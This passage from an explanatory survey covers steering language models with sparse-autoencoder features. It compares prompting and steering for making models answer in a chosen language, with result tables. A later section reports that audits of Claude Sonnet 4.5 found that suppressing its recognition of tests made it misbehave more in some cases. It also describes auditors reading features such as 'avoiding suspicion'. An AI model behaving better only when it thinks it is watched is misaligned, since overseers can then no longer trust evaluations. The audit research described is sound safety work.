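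Zwirner and colleagues also gave Llama 3.1 8B English passages with English questions and wanted the answers in another language. GPT-4 judged whether each answer was correct. There were 100 questions per language:

| Language | Method | Answers in that language | Correct, out of all answers | Correct, out of those in that language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Steering | 38% | 27% | 71% |
| | Prompting | 36% | 27% | 75% |
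| | Both | 84% | 60% | 71% |
| Spanish | Steering | 80% | 44% | 55% |
| | Prompting | 29% | 18% | 62% |
| | Both | 95% | 64% | 67% |
| Chinese | Steering | 82% | 46% | 58% |
| | Prompting | 20% | 13% | 65% |
| | Both | 96% | 55% | 57% |

Here the combination clearly worked best, whereas with Auto Steer it still suffered most of the damage that steering caused. The last column shows that steered answers were correct 4 to 7 percentage points less often than prompted ones, but the prompted figure for Chinese is based on only 20 answers and has a standard error of about 11 points. The prompted model may also have switched languages mainly on easy questions. A better baseline would be how often the unsteered model answers the same questions correctly in English, which Zwirner and colleagues did not report. They also used base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, so prompting would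 probably work better in an instruction-tuned version.

*LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) addresses a problem with choosing features by their activations on a single language. In a set of German sentences, for example, the features active in every sentence mostly respond to punctuation, spaces and other things that all languages share. To remove them, the method also runs sequences of random tokens through the model and discards every feature that is consistently active on those sequences. From about 100 sentences, this typically leaves fewer than five features per language. The steering vector is the sum of their decoder directions, weighted by their average activations. Without the filter, the share of outputs in the right language fell to about one eighteenth in Llama 3.1 8B.

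LangFIR can combine several features, but one feature already gave strong results, and adding more helped only modestly. Successful language steering therefore depends more on finding the right feature than on combining many.

Wong and colleagues tested translation into twelve languages, as well as answers in five languages to questions about English passages. The translation score multiplies the share of outputs in the right language by their BLEU score. F1 in this test measures the overlap in words between an answer and the reference answer. Averaged over two Gemma 3 models and Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

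| Method | Translation | Answers to questions (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.6 | 13.2 |
| Prompting | 30.8 | 10.8 |
| Difference in means | 20.5 | 18.9 |
| LangFIR | 21.8 | 19.4 |

Prompting did better on translation and worse on questions, as Zwirner and colleagues also found. Wong and colleagues found that the prompted models almost always answered in English, and suggest that the long English passage outweighed the instruction. LangFIR's lead over difference in means is small, and on questions difference in means did better in one of the three models. LangFIR's main advantage is that it needs text in only one language, while difference in means used matching sentences in several.

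Wong and colleagues also checked for effects on other languages by removing the target language's top two features from Llama's residual stream. The model became worse at predicting text in that language, with a negligible effect on the others. The exception was English, where removing the features changed almost nothing. However, a feature that affects only the target language when removed may also affect others when amplified. Andrylie and colleagues found that suppressing their language features mainly hurt the target language, whereas amplifying them hardly affected that language and could affect others. Since steering amplifies features, side effects should be tested with the features amplified.

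### Use in developers' audits

Developers also steer models to examine them. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, its researchers investigated whether the model behaved well partly because it recognised tests. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, they found SAE features related to evaluations that became active more often during post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's behaviour. To suppress the model's awareness of being tested, they steered along these features and along directions derived from contrasting statements that a scenario was real or fictional.

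The model then said less often that it might be in a test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that in some cases it also misbehaved more often, though it remained at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. Anthropic concluded that the model's internal recognition of tests influences some of its behaviour even when it doesn't mention them.

General damage to the model could also explain the result of an audit like this. A model that reasons less well may fail to notice a test and may also make worse decisions, without the first causing the second. To rule this out, one would steer with random features at the same strength to see whether misbehaviour rises as much, and run a knowledge test on the steered model. Using two kinds of direction helps guard against errors in any one SAE feature, but both could still damage the model.

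Side effects on behaviour related to the target are harder to rule out. Hua mentions that one of the features was labelled "AI safety". Suppressing it might directly weaken the model's concern for safety, which would increase misbehaviour even if the model's awareness of tests had no effect. Suppressing random features can't control for this. A better control would be to suppress the same features in situations the model has no reason to think are tests, and see whether it behaves worse there too.

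Auditors can also read features without changing them. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's methods for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an SAE about two thirds of the way through the model, with features for concepts such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Reading a feature's activation doesn't change the output, so it can't lower accuracy, but it doesn't show whether the feature affects the output. The summary describes gradient attributions, which estimate that effect without a large change to the model's activations.
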